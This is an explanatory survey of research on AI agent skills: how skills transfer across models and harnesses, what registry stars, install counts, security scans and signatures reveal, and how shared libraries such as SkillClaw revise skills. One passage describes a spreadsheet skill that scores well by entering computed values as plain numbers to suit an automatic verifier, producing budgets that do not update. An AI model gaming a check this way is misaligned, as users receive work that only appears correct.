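A test of a skill covers only the model and harness its author used. If bank-csv-import's author tested it with Claude in Claude Code, the result may not hold for someone who loads the skill into Codex, which runs a different model.

Transfer studies differ in whether they test a skill with another model, in another harness or on new tasks of the same type. That is a large part of why one study found losses in a quarter of its comparisons and another found gains of around 40 points for every model.

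### Skills that one model writes and another uses

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 combinations of a model that writes a skill, a model that uses it and a type of task. First, the model that would use the skill attempted a set of practice tasks. The writing model read the records of these attempts, including the failures, and condensed them into one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The model that had attempted the practice tasks then did new tasks of the same type with and without the skill, three times each.

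The skill raised the score in 75% of the combinations and lowered it in 25%.

| Type of task | Combinations with a lower score | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 47% | +0.5 |
| Web search (SEAL-0) | 33% | +2.3 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL-v4) | 17% | +2.9 |
| Spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) | 13% | +3.6 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 13% | +2.1 |

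Each skill in this test came from the practice runs of the model that later used it, unlike a skill that someone downloads. In 25 of the 150 combinations, that model also wrote the skill. The score fell in 5 of those 25, with an average gain of 2.4 points, compared with 32 of the 125 in which a different model wrote the skill, with an average gain of 2.3 points. Having another model write the skill therefore did little harm in itself.

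Many of the losses are also small, with 20 of the 37 below two points and the largest at 5.7. If the skills had no effect, about half of the comparisons would be negative by chance, which is close to the 47% in ALFWorld. But the ALFWorld results differ by model. GPT-5.4 gained from all five writers' skills, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two Qwen models lost in 12 of their 15 combinations. Some of this difference could still be chance, because a model's five results share one baseline, and a baseline that is high by luck makes all five skills look worse.

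A model that is good at a task doesn't necessarily write good skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the highest spreadsheet score without a skill, 37.2%, but the skills it wrote raised scores by only 1.7 points on average, the least of the five writers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 25.0% without a skill but wrote the best spreadsheet skills, which raised scores by an average of 5.9 points.

Reading the skills was also a poor guide to how well they would work. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of skills for the same model and type of task, and asked which would work better. It was right for 46.4% of 151 pairs, which is close to chance. When the skills' actual results differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% when it was given three criteria: whether a skill explains why agents fail, gives specific steps and forbids risky actions. But the researchers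 had derived these criteria from the same set of results, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new skills.

One smaller test in the study more closely resembles using a downloaded skill file. GPT-5.4-mini wrote two spreadsheet skills, one based on practice runs by GPT-5.4 and the other on practice runs by the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, and all six models used each skill. The skill based on GPT-5.4's runs raised every model's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The skill based on Qwen3.5-9B's runs lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points and gave some other models modest gains.

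Records of the spreadsheet runs suggest why models respond differently. With a skill, GPT-5.4 more often calculated a result in Python and checked it after writing it to the file. Qwen3.5-9B switched from rewriting whole tables to editing the workbook in place. Editing in place preserves the layout better but takes more steps, and the small model made more mistakes carrying them out.

### The same skills in nine combinations of model and harness

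Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, kept the skills fixed and changed both the model and the harness. They ran 87 SkillsBench tasks without and with the benchmark's own skills, using three models in each of three harnesses. The table gives the pass rates.

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1% → 54.0% | 30.7% → 47.9% | 24.1% → 43.7% |
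| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% → 44.4% | 35.6% → 50.2% | 36.4% → 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 6.9% | 3.4% → 17.2% | 13.4% → 24.5% |

The skills raised the average in all nine combinations, but by very different amounts. Qwen gained 4.6 points in Codex and 13.8 in OpenClaw from the same files. Part of each gain may come from the prompt, since agents with skills were also explicitly asked to consult them.

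On 32 of the 87 tasks (36.78%), the skills raised the pass rate in at least one combination and lowered it in at least one other. This is limited evidence that skills don't transfer reliably, because each combination had only three runs per task with the skills and three without. If a task's skills had no effect and every combination passed it in 90% of runs, each combination would still show a gain about 20% of the time and a loss about as often. Over nine combinations, the probability of at least one of each would be about 75%. Many tasks are more stable than this, but the number of tasks on which the skills really help some combinations and hurt others could still be well below 32.

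The run records give stronger evidence for some individual tasks. The exam-block-sequencing task was to schedule exams by any method. Its skills recommended integer programming, which searches for the best schedule under a set of exact constraints. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and timed out in all three with them. In one of the failed runs, it set up the problem incorrectly, fixed the mistake and spent the rest of its time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills and harness. In one of them its solver also stopped early, but the model switched to a simpler method and kept a schedule that worked. The recommended method was sound, but DeepSeek needed a fallback when it got stuck.

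The harness can also change the result for the same two models. In the main spreadsheet test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points with a skill from GPT-5.4-mini. When they repeated the comparison in Codex, it lost 5.5 points. Without any skill, GPT-5.4 scored 53.5% in Codex, up from 37.2% in the original harness, so Codex may already have provided some of the help the skill gave in the main test. Over 12 combinations in Claude Code and Codex, the average gain was only 0.4 points.

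Instructions outside the skill folder also affect results. On 41 tasks with at least three skills each, Cheng and colleagues wrote a plan specifying which skill to use at each step and which file to pass to the next. Adding the plan raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points compared with using the same skills alone. If an author's project already contains such a plan, someone who copies only the skills may get worse results than the author did.

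### When the best match is not the best skill

Most users choose a skill because it seems to fit their task. To test how well this works, Cheng and colleagues searched 37,596 public skills for alternatives to the benchmark's own skills on 23 tasks. A language model read the candidates' full instructions and ranked them by relevance. Agents then tried the top five for each task in three of the nine combinations, which gave 69 groups of five skills. In 16 of these groups (23.19%), at least one lower-ranked skill had a higher pass rate than the top-ranked one.

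Each first choice had three runs and was compared with four other candidates, so it would sometimes do worse than one of them by chance even if the ranking were perfect. However, all five candidates did equally well in 42 of the groups. In the 27 groups where they differed, the first choice was best or tied for best in only 11.

The top-ranked public skills still helped on average in two of the three combinations. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 36.2% of runs without them, 42.0% with them, and 49.3% with the benchmark's own skills. DeepSeek in OpenClaw rose from 29.0% to 40.6% with the public skills. Qwen in OpenCode fell from 17.4% to 14.5%, but this is a difference of two runs out of 69.

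A skill can be relevant to a task and still fall short. In one task, the agent had to convert laboratory measurements to common units, but the data didn't include the unit for each value. The first choice, medical-unit-converter, could convert a value only if the agent already knew its unit. The second, clinical-data-cleaner, included normal ranges that help identify a wrong unit, and steps for removing incomplete records.

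The researchers then reranked the candidates by how many of a task's required operations each one supported. The new top candidates passed 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points more often, which is three or four extra runs out of 69. The researchers developed the method after looking at these tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. But a careful user could make the same comparison by hand, by listing the operations a task requires and checking which ones the skill leaves out.

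### Studies in which almost every transfer helped

Two studies had much more favourable results. In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write skills for 85 SkillsBench tasks. A separate session of the model wrote tests for the output, and Opus revised each skill until its output passed. The system then ran the benchmark's hidden tests, which returned only a pass or a fail. After a fail, Opus continued revising the skill, for up to five rounds of hidden tests.

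The finished skills raised Opus 4.6's pass rate from 30.6% to 71.1%. Six other models then used them and gained between 35.4 and 44.1 percentage points each. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, rising from 10.4% to 54.5%. Five of the six ran in a different harness from the one Opus had used, so the skills also transferred across harnesses.

In *SKILLREVISE* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote skills and revised them after failed runs. Four other models then used the final versions on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved. Opus 4.7 solved 16 of the tasks without a skill, 33 with GPT-5.5's skills, and 41 with skills revised based on its own runs. The transferred skills also helped the other three models, but Kimi K2.6 solved only 19 tasks with them, up from 16 without a skill, compared with 33 using skills revised based on its own runs.

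The gap between 33 and 41 probably overstates how much a skill needs to suit its model. GPT-5.5 normally also rewrote the skills for Opus 4.7, so both sets of skills usually had the same author. Skills revised on a model's own runs could also get up to three new versions after the first, with test results in between, and revision stopped as soon as the model passed. The transferred skills were not revised, so some of the extra passes may reflect the extra attempts.

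### Why the results differ so much

The six models in *CoEvoSkills* did the same tasks that Opus 4.6 had developed the skills for. If a skill included a script that solved its task, another model might only have to run it. The gains show that models from several companies can follow the same instructions, but not that the instructions work on a different user's files. Similarly, testing bank-csv-import with seven models on one British statement would not reveal its date error.

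*SKILLREVISE* also used a favourable selection of tasks, since GPT-5.5 had already solved all 57. On the full benchmarks, which total 206 tasks, GPT-5.5's untested first drafts of skills helped four of the five models, including GPT-5.5 itself, but Opus 4.7 solved 47 tasks with them and 55 without. The loss came from 70 difficult software tasks, where Opus dropped from 32 solved to 23 while GPT-5.5 went from 28 to 29. With the revised skills, Opus solved 31. An author who tested the first drafts only with GPT-5.5 would not have seen the problem.

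Testing on separate tasks can help without this kind of selection. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes changes to an agent's skills based on lessons from its practice runs. The system keeps a change only if the score rises on a set of validation tasks, and the final test uses a third set. The researchers gave the resulting skills to other models, testing 56 combinations of the model that wrote the skill, the model that used it and the benchmark. By the published scores, performance fell below the level without a skill in only seven combinations, and in four of those by 1.2 points or less.

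Qwen3.5-9B was tested in both *WikiSkill* and the study by Huang and colleagues, which did not check skills on validation tasks. In both, it scores about 35% on ALFWorld without a skill. Skills from other models changed that score by between −3.0 and +0.3 points in the study by Huang and colleagues, but raised it to about 70% in *WikiSkill*. Skills for household chores therefore don't always transfer badly. *WikiSkill*'s check on validation tasks probably helped, though its repeated rounds of practice and revision may have mattered just as much.

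A verifier can also reward a skill for something that users wouldn't want. One of the best spreadsheet skills in the study by Huang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points. Its instructions required the agent to calculate results itself and enter them as plain numbers, never relying on the spreadsheet program to evaluate formulas. This suits an automatic test that reads the cells without recalculating them. But if a person changes an expense in a budget made this way, the total doesn't update. The skill would transfer well to any model scored by the same verifier but could still be faulty for ordinary office work.

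Baselines explain some of the remaining difference. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, evaluate a skill by counting "repairs", tasks that the agent passes only with the skill, and "regressions", tasks that it passes only without. Suppose a model solves a share *b* of tasks without the skill, and the skill repairs a share *r* of its failures and breaks a share *g* of its successes. The change in its pass rate is then:

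(1 − *b*)*r* − *bg*

If a skill repairs 50% of a model's failures (*r*) and breaks 10% of its successes (*g*), a model that solves 40 of 100 tasks gains 30 and loses 4, for a net gain of 26. A model that already solves 90 gains 5 and loses 9, for a net loss of 4. The models in *CoEvoSkills* started with pass rates between 4.9% and 30.6%, so they had many failures to repair and few successes to lose. In the ALFWorld test by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 87.6%, and the five skills had almost no effect on it.

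A model that does poorly without a skill won't necessarily improve much with one, because it may be unable to carry out the instructions. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen in Codex failed nearly every task at baseline, yet it gained less than any other combination of model and agent.

### General procedures and workarounds

A skill that a weak model develops from its own failures may contain advice that only a weak model needs. The spreadsheet results in *WikiSkill* are an example. The table shows how each model did with skills from Qwen3.5-4B and from the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

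| Model using the skill | No skill | Skill from Qwen3.5-4B | Skill from Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% |

The small model's skills raised its own score by 6.5 points and cut Gemini's by 32.4. From the run records, Tang and colleagues identified two reasons for Gemini's drop. First, the skills included rules about writing Python commands on a single line and converting values to text. These rules had prevented errors by the small model, but they hindered Gemini, which could have written a single script for the whole job. Second, the skills split the inspection of a file into many small checks, and Gemini sometimes reached its step limit before finishing the task.

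Both pieces of advice were right for the model that produced them, so the usual check, a validation test with that model, cannot catch the problem. A reader might also miss it, since a rule about single-line commands looks like an ordinary coding convention.

The same small model's skills transferred very well on a mathematical reasoning benchmark, raising Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5% and Gemma's from 33.9% to 73.1%. Gemma reached only 56.7% with its own skills. Tang and colleagues say this is because the skills captured general procedures. That may be true, but all five models started between 28% and 34% on this benchmark despite their very different sizes, so they may have shared some trouble with the question format. If so, the skills would help any model on this benchmark but help less with other mathematics.

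A skill can also suit another model better than the one that wrote it. Qwen3.5-4B's skills for finding information in long documents lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. The larger model followed the search procedure, while the smaller one tended to abandon it partway through and read the documents as it usually did. An author who tested these skills only with the smaller model would probably have discarded them.

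### When a newer model loads an older skill

Users replace their models more readily than their skills, so a workaround can remain in a skill after the model that needed it has been replaced. Suppose bank-csv-import includes a step to process bank statements 50 rows at a time because an early model lost track of long ones. A newer model might handle the whole file in one script, but with the skill loaded it would probably still work in batches. The totals would be right, but the work would take more time and tokens than necessary.

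*WikiSkill* again provides the nearest evidence on model upgrades, because it tests skills from Qwen3.5-4B on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from a later generation. The older model's skills raised the newer model's scores by 10.8 to 28.7 points on four of the five benchmarks. On spreadsheets, they made no real difference. The newer model scored 40.6% with them and 40.8% without a skill, compared with 81.7% with its own skills. A user who kept the old spreadsheet skill after upgrading would see no drop in performance, but the new model would score about half of what it could with a better skill.

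This comparison can't separate the effect of version from that of size, since the newer model has nearly seven times as many parameters. *CoEvoSkills* includes two Claude models, but both are older than the one that wrote the skills. None of the studies discussed here changes only the version. A study could do this by taking skills developed with one version and running the same tasks on that version and its successor, each with and without the skills. The results would distinguish skills the successor no longer needs, because it already passes most tasks without them, from skills that make it perform worse.

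Users can run a small version of this test themselves. Anthropic advises repeating a skill's tests when the model changes, but this is useful here only if the tests are also run without the skill. Even if every test still passes with the skill, it may be adding nothing, or the new model may have done extra work to get around its advice. The comparison matters most for instructions that limit how the agent works, such as a fixed batch size or a ban on certain commands.

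Such instructions are easier to review if the author has written down why they are there. In *WikiSkill*, every skill folder has a second file, PURPOSE.md, which links the skill to the recorded failures that led to it. The standard skill format requires nothing similar, but an author could add a line to bank-csv-import naming the model that lost track of long statements. A later maintainer would then know which step to try removing first.

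## Stars, downloads, scans and badges: what they say about whether a skill works

The registry page for a skill that handles bank statements is more likely to show a star count, an install count and the result of a security scan than test results like these, which are rare. Such counts and scan results are trust signals, meaning anything a registry shows that users take as a reason to rely on a skill. Very few trust signals come from running the skill on a task.

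### What three registries show

skills.sh, which the software company Vercel operates, ranks skills by installs. Each skill's page also shows the source repository, the organisation behind it, the agents on which people use the skill most, and the results of security audits by partner companies. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, lists downloads, installs, stars and the status of its own security scan, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. SkillsMP shows GitHub's figures for the skills it collects and lets users sort by popularity.

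| Figure | What increases it |
|---|---|
| GitHub stars, on skills.sh and SkillsMP | Someone bookmarks or recommends the whole repository |
| Installs on skills.sh | Someone who shares usage data installs the skill with the site's command-line tool |
| Installs on ClawHub | A user who is logged in to the command-line tool installs the skill for the first time |

Popularity on one site can't be compared directly with popularity on another. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of 6,309 listings, had to analyse SkillsMP and ClawHub separately because SkillsMP provides stars and ClawHub provides download counts.

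### Stars belong to the repository

Because GitHub users star whole repositories, a skill can have a high star count without anyone having looked at it. skills.sh's *find-skills* (2026) shows a copy of a Vercel skill with 3,900 installs in someone else's repository, which has 86,000 stars. Another skills.sh listing shows a skill with one weekly install in a repository with 2,000 stars. The site had first recorded that skill only two days earlier, so the low install count is no surprise, but the listing already showed the repository's stars.

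A repository's stars suggest that many people wanted to remember or recommend something in it. That is a reason to think the repository is useful, but only a weak reason to trust any particular file. The collection wshobson/agents had almost 27,000 stars while one of its skills still included an instruction to run react-codeshift. In Seddik's study, stars were also a poor way to find the repositories that others copy from.

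A skill can gain credibility from the place that accepts it. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR showed this by placing a harmless fake skill in a popular marketplace, where it reached about 26,000 agents by AIR's own count.

Some registries also use stars as an entry requirement. When SkillsMP listed 17,570 skills, its home page gave a minimum of two stars per repository. The author of bank-csv-import could meet this by asking two friends to star the repository.

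### Installs count decisions to try a skill

When someone installs a skill through skills.sh, the tool sends the skill's name, the agent's name, a rough time and a short fingerprint of the connection. skills.sh's *Privacy* says the fingerprint is used only to remove repeats within an hour, so a person who reinstalls a skill the next day may well count twice. The site collects nothing from the agent's sessions, so its data can't show whether the agent ever loaded the skill or whether the result was right. skills.sh's *Documentation* nevertheless claims that the data help to surface the "most popular and useful skills".

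ClawHub counts each user once, but its figures don't fall when people remove a skill, because uninstalling sends no message to the registry. OpenClaw's *Telemetry* says that even the "current" installs figure includes everyone who has reported an install and has not deleted their usage data. An American who tried bank-csv-import, saw the wrong totals and removed it would still be in both counts.

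Download and install counts can also differ widely. The ClawHub listing for Jeff's *Clawhub Skills Stats*, a skill that looks up such figures, showed 396 downloads and one install. The install count leaves out people who weren't logged in, so the skill may have had more than one user, and some of the downloads may have come from automated programs. Neither number is a good estimate of how many people used the skill.

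Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* reports that people tried to inflate their install counts within days of the launch. Vercel then built an agent that searches the data for suspicious patterns, such as installs spread evenly around the clock or several repositories surging at the same moment. If a person confirms the finding, Vercel reduces the skill's count or removes the skill from the ranking. This makes the install count more accurate, but the count still doesn't measure whether the skill works.

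Agents rely on these numbers too. Vercel's find-skills, the skill in the copy with 86,000 stars, helps an agent search for other skills. Its instructions, reproduced by Open Skill Index, tell the agent to verify a skill's quality before recommending it. The agent should first check the install count and prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs. It should also consider the source's reputation and GitHub stars, according to Gen Agent Trust Hub's *find-skills* (2026), a security audit. An agent that follows this advice steers users towards skills that earlier users installed, and each new install makes the next recommendation more likely.

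### How a crowd can settle on the wrong skill

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled this kind of feedback in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and showed that sensible people can follow each other into a mistake. In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has an imperfect private hint about the right choice and can see what earlier people chose, but not their hints. Once the earlier choices outweigh any single hint, it makes sense to ignore one's own and copy the others. In this situation, called an informational cascade, later choices add no information because people would have made them whatever their own hint was.

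Suppose a skill is equally likely to be good or bad, and a quick trial gives each user the right verdict 70% of the time. The first user follows the result of the trial. The second user does the same if it agrees with the first user's choice. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second user tosses a coin. For a bad skill, the first two users can do the following:

| First two users | Calculation | Probability |
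|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the bad skill | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ | 19.5% |
| Both reject it | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ | 59.5% |
| One adopts and one rejects | The remainder | 21.0% |

If the first two users both adopt the skill, the third should too, even after an unfavourable trial. Two adoptions are about 3.1 times as likely for a good skill as for a bad one (59.5 / 19.5), while an unfavourable trial is only 2.3 times as likely for a bad skill as for a good one (0.7 / 0.3). Every later user is in the same position as the third. If the first two users disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two start again.

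About 25% of cascades therefore end in the wrong choice (0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595)). Someone who ignored the crowd and relied on a single trial would be wrong 30% of the time. So in this model, a thousand adoptions are only slightly better evidence than one quick trial. If a thousand people each ran an independent trial and published the result, the majority would almost certainly be right.

The exact figure depends on what users do when the evidence is balanced. If they trusted their own trial instead of tossing a coin, only 15.5% of cascades would be wrong. The model assumes that all trials are equally accurate and independent, that everyone sees every earlier choice in order, and that the same choice is right for everyone. Skill users don't fit these assumptions very well. An install count leaves out people who looked at a skill and decided against it. bank-csv-import is a good choice for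 a British user but a bad one for an American, so even honest choices by British users would mislead the American.

The starting assumption of even odds may also be too generous. In the later version of SWE-Skills-Bench, Han and colleagues classed only four of the 98 skills as clearly helpful. If only 4% of skills helped, a favourable result from a trial with 70% accuracy would raise a skill's chance of being helpful to only about 9%. At those odds, a careful user who had to pay for each skill would install none. People install skills anyway, presumably because installing them is free and they expect better odds.

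The biggest departure from the example is that many adopters never test a skill. They may copy a whole catalogue, or let an agent choose by install count. Suppose half of the users in the example don't try the skill and instead follow the user before them, tossing a coin if there is no majority to follow. If the other users wrongly assume that everyone has tried it, the share of wrong cascades rises from 25% to 37%. If nine in ten users don't try it, the share rises to 47%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

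Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch emphasise that cascades are also easy to break. The crowd's choice is based on so little information that a small amount of new public evidence can reverse it. One credible published test could outweigh a very large number of installs.

### What popularity can filter out

The model leaves out what people learn after adopting a skill, which should work in favour of popular skills. If a skill crashes or produces obvious nonsense, users will probably drop it, complain about it and stop recommending it. The total number of installs won't fall, but it will grow more slowly. A popular skill also has more users who might report a problem to its author.

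There is some evidence that popular skills are safer. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found almost no critical security problems in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, whereas a single type of critical warning applied to as many as 10.9% of all skills on ClawHub. The difference may be due to popularity or to the registries themselves, because the researchers did not scan the rest of skills.sh. Even among the popular skills, up to 9% had patterns that an attacker might exploit, such as careless handling of passwords.

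The argument that popular skills are useful depends on whether users can see when a skill fails. Users who don't know that their monthly totals are wrong have no reason to drop the skill that produced them. Even an error message may not be enough, as with the react-codeshift command.

No published study appears to have tested whether skills with more stars or installs improve an agent's results more. Researchers have mostly used popularity to choose which skills to study. Hong and colleagues, for instance, required at least ten downloads a week before they selected by stars, and *Beyond Maliciousness* deliberately excluded both the most popular listings and the unused ones. *SkillsVote* (2026), which describes a system for managing large skill collections, warns that "discovery metadata is not execution evidence", which is a reasonable argument but not a measurement. The nearest experiment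 is by Cheng and colleagues, who studied relevance rather than popularity and found that the best-matching skill was not always the most useful.

Such a study would not be difficult to start, because researchers have already tested agents with and without dozens of public skills. They could compare the gain from each skill with its install count from before the tests. They would have to compare skills on the same subject, since a skill for a widely used tool will attract more users whether or not it is any good. They would also need skills whose effects differ. If almost all of them have no detectable effect, as in SWE-Skills-Bench, there is very little variation for popularity to predict.

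### What a security scan looks for

Vercel uses a language model to review every skill that someone installs through skills.sh, and repeats the review whenever the files change. The model reads the text files in the skill's folder and labels the skill safe or suspicious. It mainly checks whether a user could read the skill and understand what it will do, so it looks for hidden code, passwords in the text, and commands that download and run something without explanation. The site hides suspicious skills from its rankings and search results, and excludes a skill entirely if it fails every partner's audit.

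According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub's scan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description and requested permissions match its contents. A "Pass" means the scan found no visible issue above low risk. In an audit from May, ClawHub (2026) notes that its scanner does not execute the skill. The bank skill would very likely pass this scan.

Scanners often disagree even about security. *Inside the Skill Market* compared two scanners' verdicts on ClawHub's software-engineering skills in June 2026. VirusTotal checks files for malware, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector is made for agent skills. Both scanners flagged the same 19.6% of the skills as suspicious, VirusTotal alone flagged another 11.4%, and SkillSpector alone flagged another 17.3%. So they agreed on only about four in ten of the skills that either flagged.

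VirusTotal and SkillSpector can disagree about a skill without either being wrong. When the researchers read some of the skills on which the two disagreed, they found that VirusTotal mostly flagged risky code, such as commands built from unchecked input, while SkillSpector more often flagged overly broad instructions or unclear permissions. A user who sees a single green mark doesn't know which of these risks the scan covered. The problem grows when an agent combines skills from several registries. As *Skill-Composer* (2026) points out, each marketplace applies its own rules, so the combined skills may never have passed a common standard. *Skill-Composer* itself selects skills from several marketplaces and does not consider security at any step.

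### Ratings of quality

Some marketplaces go further and rate quality. *Inside the Skill Market* collected these ratings for software-engineering skills on four sites.

| Marketplace | What it rates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Malware, security risks, and whether instructions and permissions fit the stated purpose | 48.3% suspicious to at least one scanner |
| SkillHub | Security, practicality, output quality, clarity, maintainability and innovation | Mostly high scores |
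| SkillNet | Safety, completeness, executability, cost awareness and maintainability | Almost all good or average |
| SkillsMP | Nothing | None |

The researchers found that SkillHub's ratings, even the one for "output quality", mainly describe a skill's files and can't show whether the skill works in other settings. They also suspect that the scores are too similar to separate better skills from worse ones. Even in innovation, the weakest category, only 6% of skills scored 5 or lower.

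The most relevant rating is SkillNet's executability, which is meant to show whether an agent can run the skill reliably in an isolated environment. Only 0.5% of skills were rated "poor", usually because a script was missing, a tool was undefined or a code example was wrong. Completeness ratings were lower, with 44.3% of skills only average, often because they left out prerequisites or what to do when a step fails. A complete, executable skill can still give the wrong answer, and Kevin and colleagues found no sign that better-written skills help more.

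### Signatures and named publishers

NVIDIA's verified skills programme combines most of these signals. When NVIDIA announced it in May 2026, "verified" meant that the company had catalogued, scanned, signed and documented the skill. Each skill comes from the team responsible for the product it covers. NVIDIA scans it with SkillSpector and adds a cryptographic signature, a small file that anyone can use to check that the skill came from NVIDIA and that nobody has changed it since.

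The signature covers every file in the folder, so checking it would reveal a change to a script or an instruction. It is very good evidence of origin, which most copied skills lack. But a signature can be valid even if the instructions are wrong. If NVIDIA signed bank-csv-import, users could be sure they had the original, faulty date rule, and the signature would no longer match any copy in which a user had corrected it.

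A known publisher is a sensible reason to prefer an official skill over an anonymous one. The team that makes a product is more likely to know the right commands for it, and users know where to report a mistake. An official skill can still be out of date, though. NVIDIA documents each skill in a skill card that includes known limitations, but the card can list only those the author has discovered.

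### NVIDIA's tests with and without the skill

In May, NVIDIA described evaluation as "the next layer". Its documentation now includes "evaluated" in the definition of a verified skill, and in August it published evaluation results for more than 300 skills covering over 30 of its products. The tests compare runs with and without each skill in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

With the skills, the average correctness score rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, and the effectiveness score from 39 to 78. These gains are far larger than those in SWE-Skills-Bench. One likely reason is that the tasks concern specialised NVIDIA products, about which a model has less information without a skill. The tests may also favour the skills. NVIDIA's tool can generate the test cases from the skill folder, and the effectiveness score includes whether the agent followed the expected workflow, which is more likely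 when the agent has the skill describing that workflow.

If someone generated test cases from bank-csv-import in this way, the expected answers might well assume day-first dates too. NVIDIA tells users to review the generated cases before running them, and a person could add an American bank statement during that review.

The results for single skills are much less certain than the averages. Of the skills with published results, 85% were tested with only one attempt per task in each condition, and NVIDIA gives no confidence intervals. Average gains per product ranged from about 2 to 46 points. One skill reduced the agent's token use by 77% and another, cuopt-install, increased it by 120%, but each figure comes from a single attempt.

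Users can also check a skill's scores for problems that a passing result doesn't rule out. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* explains that every skill gets a report named BENCHMARK.md that lists the agents used, the date, the scores with and without the skill, and an overall result. A skill passes if it meets the threshold in every category with at least one supported agent, regardless of how much it changes the scores. It can therefore pass without improving anything, for example if the agent already did well without it. It can also pass in Codex and do badly in Claude Code.

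Most skills on public registries have no such report. OpenClaw is trying out a tab with these results on ClawHub, but only for official organisations. Other authors can use the same open-source tool, although NVIDIA still describes its support level as experimental. According to *Tier 3*, NVIDIA's guide to these tests, authors need paid or otherwise authorised access to an evaluating model and to the agent, and an isolated environment to run the agent in. Someone who saved a skill after a single conversation about bank statements may not go to that trouble.

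### What a useful test record contains

A record of evidence for a skill should at least include the tasks, the model, the harness, the date, the number of runs, and the results with and without the skill. It should also identify the exact version of the files, which a signature can do, and describe how the verifier checked whether a result was correct.

The number of runs matters more than many authors may expect. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. This range is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a proportion. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

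(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

The baseline is also uncertain. If the agent succeeded in 7 of 10 runs without the skill, the interval would be 40% to 89%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 9 of 10. The skill may have helped, but chance alone would often produce a difference of two runs.

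These intervals cover only the tasks in the test, so the record should describe the tasks and give separate results for each type. Suppose the author of bank-csv-import tested it on 16 British and 4 American statements, with three runs per statement in each condition:

| Statements | Correct without the skill | Correct with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| British | 30 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| American | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
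| All | 40 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The overall success rate rises from 67% to 83%, so a registry that published only the average would show a clear improvement. The second row gives an American user a reason to avoid the skill and shows its author which kind of file to look at.

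## Trials of shared libraries that revise or remove their own skills

A record like this shows an author what to fix, but most authors never see results from other people's files. A shared library can collect those results, since British and American statements pass through the same system, and then correct the skill once for everyone. Researchers have built several libraries that revise their own skills this way and tested them mainly on benchmark tasks.

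### How SkillClaw edits a shared skill

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a library that many OpenClaw users share and that updates itself every night.

1. During the day, each user's agent works as usual with the shared skills. The system records the user's request, the agent's actions, the output and errors from its tools, and the final answer.
2. The system groups the sessions by the skills they used. Sessions without any skill form a separate group.
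3. For each skill, a language-model agent called the evolver reads the successful and failed sessions together. It can refine the skill, create a new one or change nothing.
4. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day's sessions, in user environments that are idle. A model compares the outcomes and accepts the new version if it does better.
5. Every agent receives the accepted edits for the next day.

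The evolver's instructions tell it to make small edits and to skip a skill when the evidence is weak. They also tell it not to blame the skill for a network failure or for an agent that didn't read the skill properly. The evolver should leave alone any passage that successful sessions support, unless failures clearly contradict it.

This last rule protects good instructions, but it could also protect the day-first instruction in bank-csv-import. If most users are British, most sessions support that instruction. A session with an American user who doesn't notice the wrong totals also looks like a success.

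### Six simulated days

The SkillClaw paper describes a six-day test with eight simulated users on tasks from the WildClawBench benchmark. One model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, wrote the edits and judged them. The paper reports results for four of the benchmark's six categories.

| Type of task | Score on day 1 | Score on day 6 | Nights with a new edit | Nights with an accepted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
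| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 5 | 1 |
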